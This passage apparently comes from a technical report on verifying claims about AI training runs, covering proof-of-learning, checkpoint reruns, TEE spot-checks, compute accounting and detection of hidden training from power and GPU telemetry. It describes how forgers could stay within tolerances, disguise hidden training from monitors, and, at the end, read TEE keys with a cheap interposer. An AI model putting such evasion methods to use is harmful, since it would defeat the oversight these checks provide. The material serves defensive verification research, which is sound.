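3. It picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W(i) and W(i+k).
4. For each pair, it loads W(i), trains for k updates on the recorded data, and gets its own version of the second checkpoint, W′(i+k).
5. It accepts the segment if the distance between W(i+k) and W′(i+k) is less than a tolerance, ε.

The Verifier calculates the distance by squaring the difference in each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the Prover recorded them as 0.50 and −0.20. If the rerun gives 0.51 and −0.18, the distance is √(0.01² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.022. The segment passes if the tolerance is 0.03.

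Jia and colleagues assumed that a forger has the finished weights and the training data, but not the random choices in the original run, such as the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. They focused on forgeries that take less computing than honest training. This focus suits model theft quite well, since someone willing to pay for the whole run would have little reason to steal the model.

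### Why honest reruns don't match

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the sum. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that different GPUs add numbers in different orders. GPUs differ in how many cores they have, so the software divides a large multiplication differently among each GPU's cores. Memory delays also change which partial result arrives first. On three types of Nvidia GPU, the same training produced different weights even with the same software, random seed and settings that are supposed to make results repeatable.

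Each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so small differences can grow. The Verifier therefore can't demand an exact match, and has to allow a larger tolerance when the checkpoints are further apart.

### What a cheat can do within the tolerance

Within two years, several papers had shown that false records could satisfy proof-of-learning. Srivastava and colleagues trace the weakness to the numerical errors that the tolerance has to allow for. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, leave open whether a complete defence exists, because that depends on whether a forger can produce valid records for a deep neural network with less computation than honest training takes. A record that passes is therefore some evidence of honest training, but nobody can reliably say how strong that evidence is.

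*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a company could cheat while staying within the tolerance. In the test, the company training the model pushes it towards wrong answers chosen in advance, as strongly as the distance check allows. The table gives the share of targeted answers that changed.

| Updates between checkpoints | BERT (language) | Qwen3-4B (language) | ResNet (images) |
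|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

These targets were easy to change because Su and colleagues chose the 100 answers about which each model was least certain. Still, the manipulation would be hard to notice in any other way. In a separate test with ten targets per model, all ten answers changed, while accuracy on ordinary questions moved by less than 0.1 percentage points.

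### A Prover who knows the true transcript

A developer hiding a forbidden run is a more dangerous forger than a thief, because it carried out the real training and can edit the true transcript. It may also be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the run itself. A rich developer might perform another 10^25 operations if that were all it took to hide the pirated novels.

Shavit calls the stricter problem "proof-of-training-transcript". A solution must accept true transcripts with high probability and reject any whose data or settings differ substantially from the real ones. He rates a scheme by J, the time the Verifier needs for the test, and F, the time a forger needs to produce a false transcript that passes. In a good scheme, J is small and F is large enough that forgery isn't worthwhile. He leaves the search for a provably secure scheme to later research.

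His most useful suggestion is to make the Prover commit to its data and settings by having the chip's firmware log a hash of them at the start of training. The weight snapshot comes later, at a random moment. To prepare a false transcript in time, the Prover would have to find data and settings that lead to weights it doesn't know yet. If it commits to the licensed text and trains on the novels, the snapshot won't fit the transcript.

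It is not obvious how to extend this to reinforcement learning, because its data don't exist before training starts. The Verifier also has to rerun part of the training, because the hash doesn't show that the Prover trained on the data it committed to.

Shavit would also require every run to generate its starting weights from a recorded seed, as in attested training. Otherwise, a developer under a compute cap could present the declared run as ten separate runs of 10^24 operations, each starting where the last ended.

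The Verifier has an advantage because the Prover must commit to its training log without knowing which tests will follow. The Verifier could keep some tests secret, just as nuclear inspectors don't disclose all their methods. It could also ask for additional checkpoints between two recorded ones. An honest Prover can recompute these in its own data centre, and they should show the model gradually improving. A forger whose recorded checkpoints weren't connected by real training would have to invent a plausible path between them.

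A snapshot contains only one chip's share of the weights, so a forger might build a false model around that genuine piece. Shavit thinks, but has not proved, that this would be about as hard as forging the whole model, because the surrounding layers would need their own believable history and would have to feed the right numbers into the genuine piece at every update.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a procedure for testing claims about training data. According to Srivastava and colleagues, it resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning. The procedure relies on models temporarily overfitting, or doing unusually well on data they have just seen. Models may not always overfit this way, and the procedure covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer.

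Su and colleagues tried a memorisation test of this kind against their own manipulation, and 86% of the targeted answers still changed, as many as with no check. But the cheating company in their experiment did use the declared data and added something to it, which a test of whether a model has seen certain data has little chance of catching.

### Making reruns match exactly

If an honest rerun gave exactly the same weights, the Verifier would need no tolerance and could compare hashes. Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights across three types of GPU. They calculated with more digits than the final weights needed and rounded after each step, which removed most of the small differences.

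Rounding doesn't always make the trainer's and auditor's results match. If the trainer's GPU gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. But copying every decision would create new mismatches. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, an auditor with 1.9999 who also rounded down would get 1. So the trainer records its decision only when a number is close enough to the halfway point that the two machines might round it differently.

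With this method, two parties obtained identical copies of ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, with 117 million. They can then settle a dispute by binary search. Each party arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree, and the two compare hashes from the top down until they find the first update on which they disagree. This takes about 19 comparisons for the roughly 519,000 updates of the declared run, and a judge then needs to repeat only the disputed update.

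However, the auditor has to repeat the whole run before the search can begin. That may be acceptable for a small company that suspects its contractor of tampering with a fine-tuned model. For routine checks of a run as large as the declared one, a Verifier would do better to combine exact matching with random samples. The extra digits also slow the calculations, and the rounding records take up space. Srivastava and colleagues' method needed less than 1/140 of the storage that proof-of-learning needs when it saves a checkpoint at every update. But Su and colleagues calculated that, for a fine-tuning job, it would need about 1,149 times as much storage as their own method. That job changed only a small part of the model, whereas the rounding records cover all of it, so the gap should be smaller for full training.

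A Verifier with the same type of chip as the Prover has an easier task, because the software can force one fixed order of addition. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that fixing the order slows the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass of the model's attention layers.

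Larger models are harder to recompute because developers often split each layer across the chips in a server, and those chips have to add up their results constantly. For large transfers, the current settings that make these sums repeatable slow the links between chips by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software for this step, but nobody has yet shown how fast it would be. The 200-billion-parameter model would probably need such software.

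### Comparing corrections instead of weights

Su and colleagues accept that reruns will differ and try to measure the differences better. Their system, OVIG, is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the starting model, the data, the settings and the random seeds. The company trains the model and commits to its checkpoints by publishing a hash. The segments that a committee will rerun are drawn at random only after the hash is published.

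After rerunning a segment, the committee has its own version of the final checkpoint. It feeds the same batch of data to this version and the original, then compares their gradients, which are the lists of corrections that training would make to the weights. Su and colleagues prefer to compare gradients because the rules for updating weights can make the effects of cheating harder to see.

They also sort the differences by size and set separate limits at many points along the scale, from the smallest to the largest, because a single overall distance could miss a large change to a few weights among millions of tiny differences. They set these limits at three times the differences they saw in honest training on ten types of accelerator, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. Comparing a random sample of 200,000 corrections instead of all 24.9 million gave almost the same limits and was about 200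 times faster.

OVIG detected four kinds of shortcut every time: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing old corrections, calculating with fewer digits than declared, and altering the input data. It also limited the targeted manipulation so tightly that none of the chosen answers changed, even with 2,000 updates between checkpoints.

OVIG added 14.3% to the computation when a five-member committee checked 5% of the segments, and 3.1% when the committee checked 1%. Keeping a checkpoint every 2,000 updates instead of every update reduced storage from 90.6 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes.

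These figures are for fine-tuning 24.9 million weights in a model of 4 billion. Su and colleagues also checked that differences that arise without cheating stayed within the limits when training could change about a billion weights, but they didn't test training spread over hundreds of machines. OVIG does not cover attacks on the optimizer state, the running averages stored in a checkpoint alongside the weights. The committee also sees all the data, which a frontier developer would not accept outside a trusted cluster.

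OVIG deters cheating partly by making the company pay a deposit, some of which it loses if a segment fails. In one example, the necessary deposit was about $2,436 when the committee checked 1% of the segments and $493 when it checked 5%, because a higher chance of detection makes up for a smaller fine. A deposit would do little to deter a state that wants a forbidden model.

### How much of a run to repeat

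Rerunning a random sample of segments takes far less compute than repeating the whole run, and it is likely to catch a cheat who has falsified many segments. If the Verifier reruns a share x of the segments and m are false, the chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − x)^m.

Suppose the developer saves 10,000 checkpoints, one about every 52 updates, or ten minutes. The table shows what share the Verifier must rerun for a 95% chance of detection, and how long that takes on a trusted cluster of 512 accelerators, each as fast as one of the developer's.

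| False segments | Tokens in them | Share to rerun | Time on 512 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 billion | 3% | 17 days |
| 10 | 8.3 billion | 26% | 147 days |
| 1 | 830 million | 95% | 540 days |

So random reruns are a reasonable way to check that nearly all the data came from the declared set, but a poor way to check that all of it did. A single false segment can contain as much text as several thousand novels, and the Verifier would have to repeat almost the entire run to find it.

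The Verifier must choose the segments after the Prover has committed to all the checkpoints. A Prover who knew the choice in advance would train honestly on those segments and cheat on the others.

Storage is a smaller problem. At 2.4 terabytes each, 10,000 checkpoints need 24 petabytes. At the disk prices that Cankaya and colleagues assumed for their network logs, this much storage would cost about €430,000, a small expense for a developer with 100,000 accelerators.

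Saving fewer checkpoints would reduce storage, but often not by enough to justify the extra recomputation. Suppose the developer cheats for one continuous stretch that covers 1% of the run. With 10,000 segments, 100 are false and the Verifier must rerun 3% of them. With 1,000 segments, storage falls to 2.4 petabytes, but only ten are false and the Verifier must rerun 26%. If the developer instead scatters 100 false updates over the whole run, about 100 segments are false either way, and shorter segments mainly reduce the computation needed for each rerun.

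This arithmetic holds only if a rerun always exposes a false segment. If half the false segments stayed within the tolerance, the Verifier would have to rerun about 6% of the segments instead of 3% to catch a cheat with 100 false segments.

A strict tolerance, by contrast, causes false alarms, in which honest segments fail the check. Before Su and colleagues tripled their limits, up to 0.433% of honest checks failed in their tests. At that rate, a Verifier who reran 295 segments of an honest run would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm. Even with the tripled limits, 1.1% of honest segments failed in one test where the data differed from those used to set the limits. A Verifier should therefore rerun a failed segment on several machines before accusing anyone.

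### Checking an ordinary GPU during the run

The Verifier can avoid storing thousands of checkpoints by checking updates as they happen. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that does this with a processor's TEE and an ordinary, untrusted GPU. The system works with GPUs that have no confidential computing mode, such as Nvidia's older V100 and A100.

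They aim to prove that a developer used differential privacy, a method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. For every example, the training program calculates a correction to the model and shrinks it if it exceeds a fixed size. It then averages the corrections and adds random noise. The noise makes the model worse, so a developer has an incentive to promise privacy but leave the noise out.

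In their system, the TEE keeps the official copy of the weights and controls the randomness. Each update goes as follows:

1. The GPU calculates the average correction and sends it to the TEE. It can't change its answer after this.
2. The TEE secretly decides at random whether to check this update, for example with a probability of 10%.
3. If it does, it repeats the calculation on the processor and compares the results.
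4. If the results are close enough, or if it chose not to check, the TEE adds the noise and updates the weights.

The chance of detecting forged updates follows the same formula as before. If each update has a 10% chance of being checked, someone who forges 29 updates has a 95% chance of being caught.

With a tolerance, a dishonest GPU could make a small change in every update and never fail a check. Ge and colleagues therefore also have the TEE add up the differences it finds and stop the run if the total exceeds a budget, even if each difference looks harmless. If a difference is unusually large, the TEE repeats the calculation at higher precision before deciding. In their example, a cheat who forges the equivalent of 40 full updates has a 98.5% chance of being caught if there is no tolerance, and a 95.8% chance if the tolerance can hide the equivalent of ten of them.

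The system increased the time needed to fine-tune language models with differential privacy by 4.4 to 14.9%. Doing all the work inside the processor's TEE took eight to nine times as long as doing it on the GPU. The models, GPT-2-medium and RoBERTa-large, were small by current standards.

Recomputing only part of a log will often miss a few forged updates. Ge and colleagues tested three ways of using such updates to improve the model, and found that 50 of them raised its scores by less than one percentage point on all but one task, where the gain was 2.3 points. They conclude that cheating on this scale isn't worthwhile for a developer who wants a better model. But a developer who wanted to expose a particular person's data could do far more damage. Under their worst-case formula, the privacy loss could grow by a factor of several hundred.

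The same design could check which data a developer trained on. If the TEE read the licensed text and verified its hash, corrections calculated from pirated novels would not match. The difficulty is the speed of the processors. Suppose those in each of the 512 servers manage 10^13 operations a second:

- 512 × 10^13 ≈ 5.1×10^15 operations a second
- 1.9×10^19 ÷ 5.1×10^15 ≈ 3,700 seconds, or about an hour, to check one update
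- 71 days ÷ 3,700 seconds ≈ 1,650 checks, or 0.3% of the updates

At that rate, a cheat who forged about 940 updates would have a 95% chance of being caught. That is only 0.2% of the run, so even these very slow checks would catch large-scale cheating. But those 940 updates contain 15 billion tokens. Nobody has built such a system for training across many servers. The tolerance also has to be set for each combination of GPU and processor. Ge and colleagues set theirs from honest runs, and tested it on only one new run to see how often it would stop honest training by mistake.

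### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

The Verifier must trust the machines used for reruns and the processor used for spot-checks by a TEE. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusted hardware, but they still take far too much computation to use on a whole training run.

The largest training proof that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list is from VeriLoRA, a system that proved one update of a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds on an A100 GPU. The update used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. At that speed, one GPU would need about four years to prove as many updates as the declared run contains, and that run's updates are far larger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a full training run would take about 500,000 times as much work as the training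 itself. By that estimate, the developer's 4,096 accelerators would need about 97,000 years to prove the declared run.

Existing proofs also cover a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed, because they require exact whole-number arithmetic, while GPUs round after almost every step. This difference may not matter much for checking whether a model gave a certain answer, but it matters more for training, where the Prover has to show that a particular sequence of operations produced exactly these weights.

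Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only random samples of the calculation. Before training, the Prover publishes a hash of the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, the accelerators hash six intermediate results per layer at every update, and a device that the Verifier controls hashes the traffic between servers. The Verifier then picks an update, and the Prover repeats it on its own GPUs. The Prover also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that randomly chosen numbers match the published hashes and were correctly computed from one another. The proof software would reproduce the GPU's rounding.

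If the Verifier makes its challenges during training, the Prover can delete older weights as it goes. For a model of 405 billion parameters, copies of the weights from the last 100 updates take up 81 terabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the calculations repeatable. Proving would cost extra. They estimate that a first version would take about three years.

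These are estimates for a system that nobody has built, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models or traffic between GPUs in the same server. Many leading models use reinforcement learning and a mixture-of-experts design, so three years seems optimistic for proving how one of them was trained.

Proofs of inference are much further along. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a free prototype that proves that a particular model gave a particular answer. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is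 about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve can prove 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds, while VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours with the same model. FlashProve still needs 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and it proves the answer of a version of the model that computes in whole numbers, which may differ from the usual version's answer.

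FlashProve could provide the last piece of evidence for the developer's claim. The Prover commits to the finished weights, and a customer can then check that an answer came from them. If the same weights appear in a signed proof of training, the customer can connect the answer to that training run. FlashProve alone can't show whether the model was trained on pirated novels.

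## Showing that no other large training run took place

Even if the developer has signed statements for every segment of its declared run and passes every recomputation, it could have trained a second model on its other 95,904 accelerators. Those had enough capacity for about 23 more runs of the declared size, and none of the evidence for the declared run covers them.

To support the claim that no other large training run took place, the Verifier has to examine everything the developer's known chips did and look for chips it doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues think computing is easier to account for than the other ingredients of AI, because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that they are easy to hide.

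### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting resembles the audit of a company's books, with chip-hours in place of money:

1. **List the chips.** The Verifier establishes how many accelerators the developer has, and of which types.
2. **Account for their hours.** The developer states what each chip was doing in every hour, including repairs and idle time.
3. **Check a sample.** The Verifier picks chip-hours at random and tests whether the declared job really ran, for example by recomputing part of it.
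4. **Measure the remainder.** The Verifier adds up the hours that nobody can explain and works out how large a run would fit into them.

Over 71 days, 100,000 accelerators have 170.4 million chip-hours. The developer's account might look like this:

- Declared run: 7.0 million
- Serving customers: 150 million
- Research and small experiments: 8.0 million
- Documented repairs and idle time: 3.7 million
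- Unexplained: 1.7 million

The unexplained hours are 1% of the total. If the chips ran at the developer's usual speed of 4×10^14 operations a second, those hours would be enough for about a quarter of the declared run's computation. The next table gives the result for other shares of unexplained hours and for chips running at their peak speed of 10^15 operations a second.

| Unexplained share | Chip-hours | Operations at usual speed | Operations at peak speed |
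|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 million | 2.5×10^25 | 6.1×10^25 |
| 4% | 6.8 million | 9.8×10^24 | 2.5×10^25 |
| 1% | 1.7 million | 2.5×10^24 | 6.1×10^24 |
| 0.1% | 170,000 | 2.5×10^23 | 6.1×10^23 |

A Verifier can rule out a second run of 10^25 operations only if less than 4.1% of the hours are unexplained, assuming the run went at the usual speed. A cautious Verifier would assume peak speed, which no real job reaches, and the limit would then be 1.6%. If the rule covered only runs above 10^26 operations, the developer could leave ten times as many hours unexplained.

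These limits apply to a single period of 71 days. A developer that left 1% unexplained in every period could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 290 days, so the Verifier has to carry the unexplained amount forward into the next period. The limits also become stricter as the fleet grows. For a company with a million accelerators, 10^25 operations are 0.4% of the 71-day total at the usual speed.

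A developer might also split a forbidden run between known and hidden chips, with each part small enough to pass. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each part at, say, half the size of the forbidden run. For the known chips, that would reduce the permitted share to about 2% at the usual speed, or 0.8% at peak.

The sample in step 3 can be small. If the developer had passed off a run of 10^25 operations as other work, about 4.1% of the chip-hours would be falsely described, and 72 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chip-hours. Whether a check then exposes the false description depends on how good the test is.

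Sampling is less effective at detecting exaggerated hours. If the developer did serve customers but needed 5% fewer chip-hours than it declared, every job in the sample would be genuine, yet the extra 7.5 million hours would be enough for another training run. The Verifier therefore has to know how fast those machines could have completed each job, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

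### A register of chips from factory to owner

The account covers only the chips on the list, so the Verifier needs a list that doesn't come from the developer alone. Baker and colleagues mention a register of individual chips, which they consider helpful but not strictly necessary. A useful register would need entries at each stage of a chip's life:

- **Manufacture.** The manufacturer enters the serial number of every working chip and, if the chip can attest, its public key. Inspectors compare the number of entries and rejects with the number of chips on the silicon wafers that the factory processed.
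- **Sale.** The seller and the buyer both report the transfer, so that a missing report shows up as a mismatch. Server makers and distributors have to report too, because many chips pass through their hands first.
- **Use.** The owner reports where each chip is and who rents it. Inspectors visit a random selection. Between visits, the Verifier can send a chip a random number and check the signed reply, which shows that the chip still exists and is switched on, though not where it is.
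- **Disposal.** An inspector sees the chip destroyed or receives it. Otherwise a working chip could leave the register as scrap.

A register that missed just one in a thousand of the estimated 4 million data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023 would leave out about 4,000 chips, almost as many as the declared run used. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 290 days with only 1,000 unregistered chips of the same speed.

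Chips sold before the register began are harder to trace. A government can order owners to register them, but would have to rely on old sales records to find any that the owners left out. Many of these chips are still useful for training. Nvidia's A100, from the generation before the H100, has a peak speed of about 3.1×10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If A100s achieved the same fraction of their peak speed as the developer's chips do, about 13,000 of them could complete the declared run in 71 days. They also have no confidential computing mode, so the Verifier couldn't get from them the signed reports that newer GPUs produce.

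Baker and colleagues point out that violations become easier over time, as factories make more and faster chips and researchers find more efficient ways to train. They doubt that any system could indefinitely prevent a specific amount of computing or a specific AI capability. In their view, verification can at best oversee the newest capabilities and give others time to prepare defences.

A hidden data centre of the necessary size might not attract much attention. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates an accelerator that draws up to about 1.1 kilowatts, including overhead. At that rate, 4,096 accelerators need 4.5 megawatts, about as much as a few thousand homes. To find such a site, the Verifier would have to rely on sales records and people. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, supplemented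 by satellite images. This part of the evidence is probably the weakest if a state wants to hide chips.

### Training spread over several sites

The unregistered chips don't all have to be in one building. Suppose several sites each hold a complete copy of the 200-billion-parameter model, train on different data and share their corrections after every update:

- 200 billion corrections × 2 bytes = 400 gigabytes
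- 400 gigabytes ÷ 12 seconds per update ≈ 33 gigabytes a second, or about 270 gigabits a second

A large company can arrange a connection of this speed between two data centres, but someone who rents machines in many places usually can't. But if the sites shared their corrections only once every 100 updates, they would need less than 3 gigabits a second on average. Sharing less often would change how the model learns, and the developer might need more computing to get the same result. A Verifier can therefore treat long distances as an obstacle to a large run, but not as proof that none took place.

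Rules that apply to each site or company separately leave another gap. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) discusses customers who split a run among several cloud companies to avoid a reporting threshold. If a run of 10^25 operations were split evenly among ten companies, each would see only 10^24. Earlier researchers argued that regulators could detect this, but Rahman and Tajdari note that each company must first be able to recognise training on its own machines. The companies would also have to report to a common Verifier, which would need to know when several customer accounts belonged to the same developer.

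Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies and host governments to report violations on their own machines or in their own territory. If a cloud company had not reported a violation that later came to light, the Verifier could treat this as a sign that the company was involved.

### How much computing a power meter can miss

The account would be more convincing if the Verifier could measure the developer's total computing independently. Every operation uses energy, and a power meter on the supply cable doesn't depend on the developer's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* that such a meter, on its own, only weakly limits how much work a developer could hide.

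The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. On an A100, the cost of a 16-bit operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because of the numbers being multiplied. The same reading can therefore mean a certain amount of work at a high cost or more work at a low cost. The largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot rule out is the smaller of these two values:

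β = (h × (r_high − r_low) + o) ÷ r_hidden

β = (1 − h) × g

- β is the hidden work, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the same time at peak speed on the declared type of work.
- h is the fraction of that capacity that the declared work uses.
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation, 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules.
- r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden operation, 0.51 picojoules.
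- o is the uncertainty about power used for anything other than calculation. It was 41.2 watts, which comes to 0.13 picojoules per operation at peak speed.
- g is the peak speed of hidden operations divided by that of declared ones. Here it is 2, because the chip handles shorter numbers faster.

The upper formula divides the energy in doubt by the cost of a hidden operation. The lower one gives the work that would fit into the capacity left over. With the measured values, they give these results:

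| Capacity used by declared work | Hidden work the meter cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 |
| 70% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 |

The developer's chips run at 40% of their peak speed, which is close to the worst case. The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound, because it assumes every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. In real runs on an A100, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy use of honest work while hiding between 0.19 and 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

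More information makes the meter more useful. The ceiling falls to 0.34 if the Verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware, measures the energy, and knows the clock speed of the developer's chips. No deployable method yet exists for checking the clock speed, and without it the ceiling stays at about 1. If the Verifier also assumes that hidden work uses at least as much energy as the real language-model layers that Kimpson and colleagues tested, the ceiling falls to 0.071. A narrower estimate of the power used for other purposes lowers it further, to 0.059.

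Even 0.059 is too high for the invented developer. Its 100,000 accelerators could perform 6.1×10^26 operations in 71 days at peak speed, and 5.9% of that is 3.6×10^25, more than three runs of the declared size. The account of chip-hours needs a limit of 1.6%. The comparison is rough because the measurements come from single A100s and nobody has worked out the formula for a whole data centre. Kimpson and colleagues used the chip's own energy counter and expect an external meter to be less precise, because it also registers cooling and power supply losses.

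### Recognising training from power, current and telemetry

A meter that takes several readings a second can also help show what type of work the chips are doing. During training, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging corrections, often about once a second, and their power use rises and falls accordingly. Serving customers' requests produces a more irregular pattern. Kimpson and colleagues looked for the training cycle in simulations of a whole data centre's power supply.

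Others have measured single GPUs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe around the supply cables of an H200 and trained a program to tell training from other work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of probe but looked for any departure from the declared work. Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry instead of a probe, taking nine readings that Nvidia GPUs provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use.

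| Study and signal | Machines and data | Detection when nobody hides the training | Detection when the operator tries to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues: facility power | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of five-minute windows | 27% of windows in the worst case, but at least 87% of runs within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp: supply current | One H200; 1,610 real five-second recordings | 97% accuracy in sorting training, inference and other work | At least 99% for three of four strategies; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra test |
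| Kimpson: supply current compared with declared work | One H200; 23.4 hours of real recordings | 100% of windows | At least 99.9% of windows, and all 188 hidden episodes in a day-long test |
| Rahman and Tajdari: telemetry | Nine GPU models; 1,404 real runs | 100% on GPU models already in its training data; 98.2% accuracy over all runs, disguised ones included | 95.2% on average for unfamiliar strategies; 43–87% for the hardest |

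The facility meter is the most practical of these for a large site, because one instrument covers many chips. It needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Kimpson and colleagues tried 46 settings for an operator trying to hide training, and in 43 of them their method still caught at least 95% of the five-minute windows. In a test with a very small model, the strategy behind the worst results in the table needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

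These percentages depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real data centre. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the customer-service part themselves and have not compared it with real recordings.

The method has two other limits when applied to the declared run. In the main simulation, the training run accounted for 90% of the peak power for computing, and the smallest share tested was 20%. The declared run used about 4% of the developer's accelerators, so if they were all at one site, the Verifier would probably need separate meters for smaller groups of machines. The method also searches for cycles of between 0.3 and 1.7 a second, whereas each update in the declared run takes about 12 seconds. To search for slower cycles, the Verifier would have to analyse longer stretches of the recording at a time.

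False alarms are a serious problem in a large fleet. The 96% figure for facility power comes with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, or about three false alarms a day at each meter. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from many windows. The combined test, applied over a whole day, had a target of one false alarm per thousand honest runs and came close to it in simulations.

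Rahman and Tajdari's program misclassified about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, it would flag some 2,900 of the developer's 95,904 other accelerators at any moment, compared with the 4,096 that a second run would use. A Verifier should therefore look for groups of chips that the program flags together for days rather than react to single results. Kimpson's monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time. At the same rate, 100,000 probes would give about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

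Whether telemetry can be trusted also depends on who controls the GPUs. A cloud company can read the telemetry of its own GPUs, and a customer who rents them normally cannot alter the readings. The company can therefore use existing chips to find unreported training by customers cheaply, though it may lose access to some readings if the customer uses confidential computing mode. When the Prover owns the machines, its software could report false values, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that future chips will protect and sign the readings.

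An external probe avoids this dependence, but inspectors must install and guard it. Kimpson's method also needs sample recordings of every declared type of work, made on the Prover's own GPU. If these recordings contain training, the monitor can miss hidden training without showing any fault. The Verifier should therefore supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training runs of its own. The experiments used a model of only 168 million parameters, and the hiding strategies did not adapt to the monitor, so performance in practice is likely to be worse than the near-perfect results reported.

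None of these studies tested the other instruments that Kimpson and colleagues suggest, such as a microphone, a thermal camera or an antenna beside the rack. An antenna might be the most useful, because it could pick up the clock speed that the Verifier needs to interpret total power use.

### Combining physical signals with attestation

Physical signals can reveal undeclared training, even on chips that don't support attestation. But they cannot identify the data or the code, and an alarm doesn't prove that a model was trained. Kimpson's monitor flagged a job that calculated corrections and then discarded them all, as well as undeclared test programs unrelated to AI.

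Attestation provides a signed proof of training that identifies the data and code of the declared run and accounts for the training pattern on its 4,096 accelerators. The Verifier should find no such pattern on the machines that the developer says were serving customers. If it does, it can recompute those chip-hours first instead of relying only on a random sample.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation rather than an immediate accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier with ambiguous evidence could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the machines concerned, and demand a temporary shutdown or impose partial penalties only if that fails. In the invented case, the developer might answer an alarm with the transcript of a small experiment it had forgotten to declare. The Verifier would then check the transcript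 and subtract the experiment's chip-hours from the unexplained remainder.

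## How attestations and logs can be forged, and at what cost

Confidential computing protects a customer from the cloud company's software and administrators, but the customer normally still relies on the company's guards and locks to keep strangers away from the hardware. A Prover under suspicion owns the building and the machines, and can work on them undisturbed for months before the declared run begins.

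An attestation report would look the same whether or not someone had attached a device to the circuit board beside the chip. Nvidia nevertheless advertises attestation for a job much like the Verifier's. Its *What Is Confidential Computing?* presents attestation as proof that hardware is genuine and unmodified, and as a basis for continuous compliance checks.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, uses "custody" to mean who controls the hardware and whether anyone has tampered with it. Processor makers supply isolation and measurements, but their attestations don't cover custody, so a TDX report from a guarded data centre looks the same as one from a garage.

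### Reading keys from memory traffic

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. The attacker needs physical access to a server and uses an interposer, a device placed between the processor and a memory module, to observe the traffic between them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al.) reports that the interposer cost under $1,000 to build from equipment that hobbyists can buy second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

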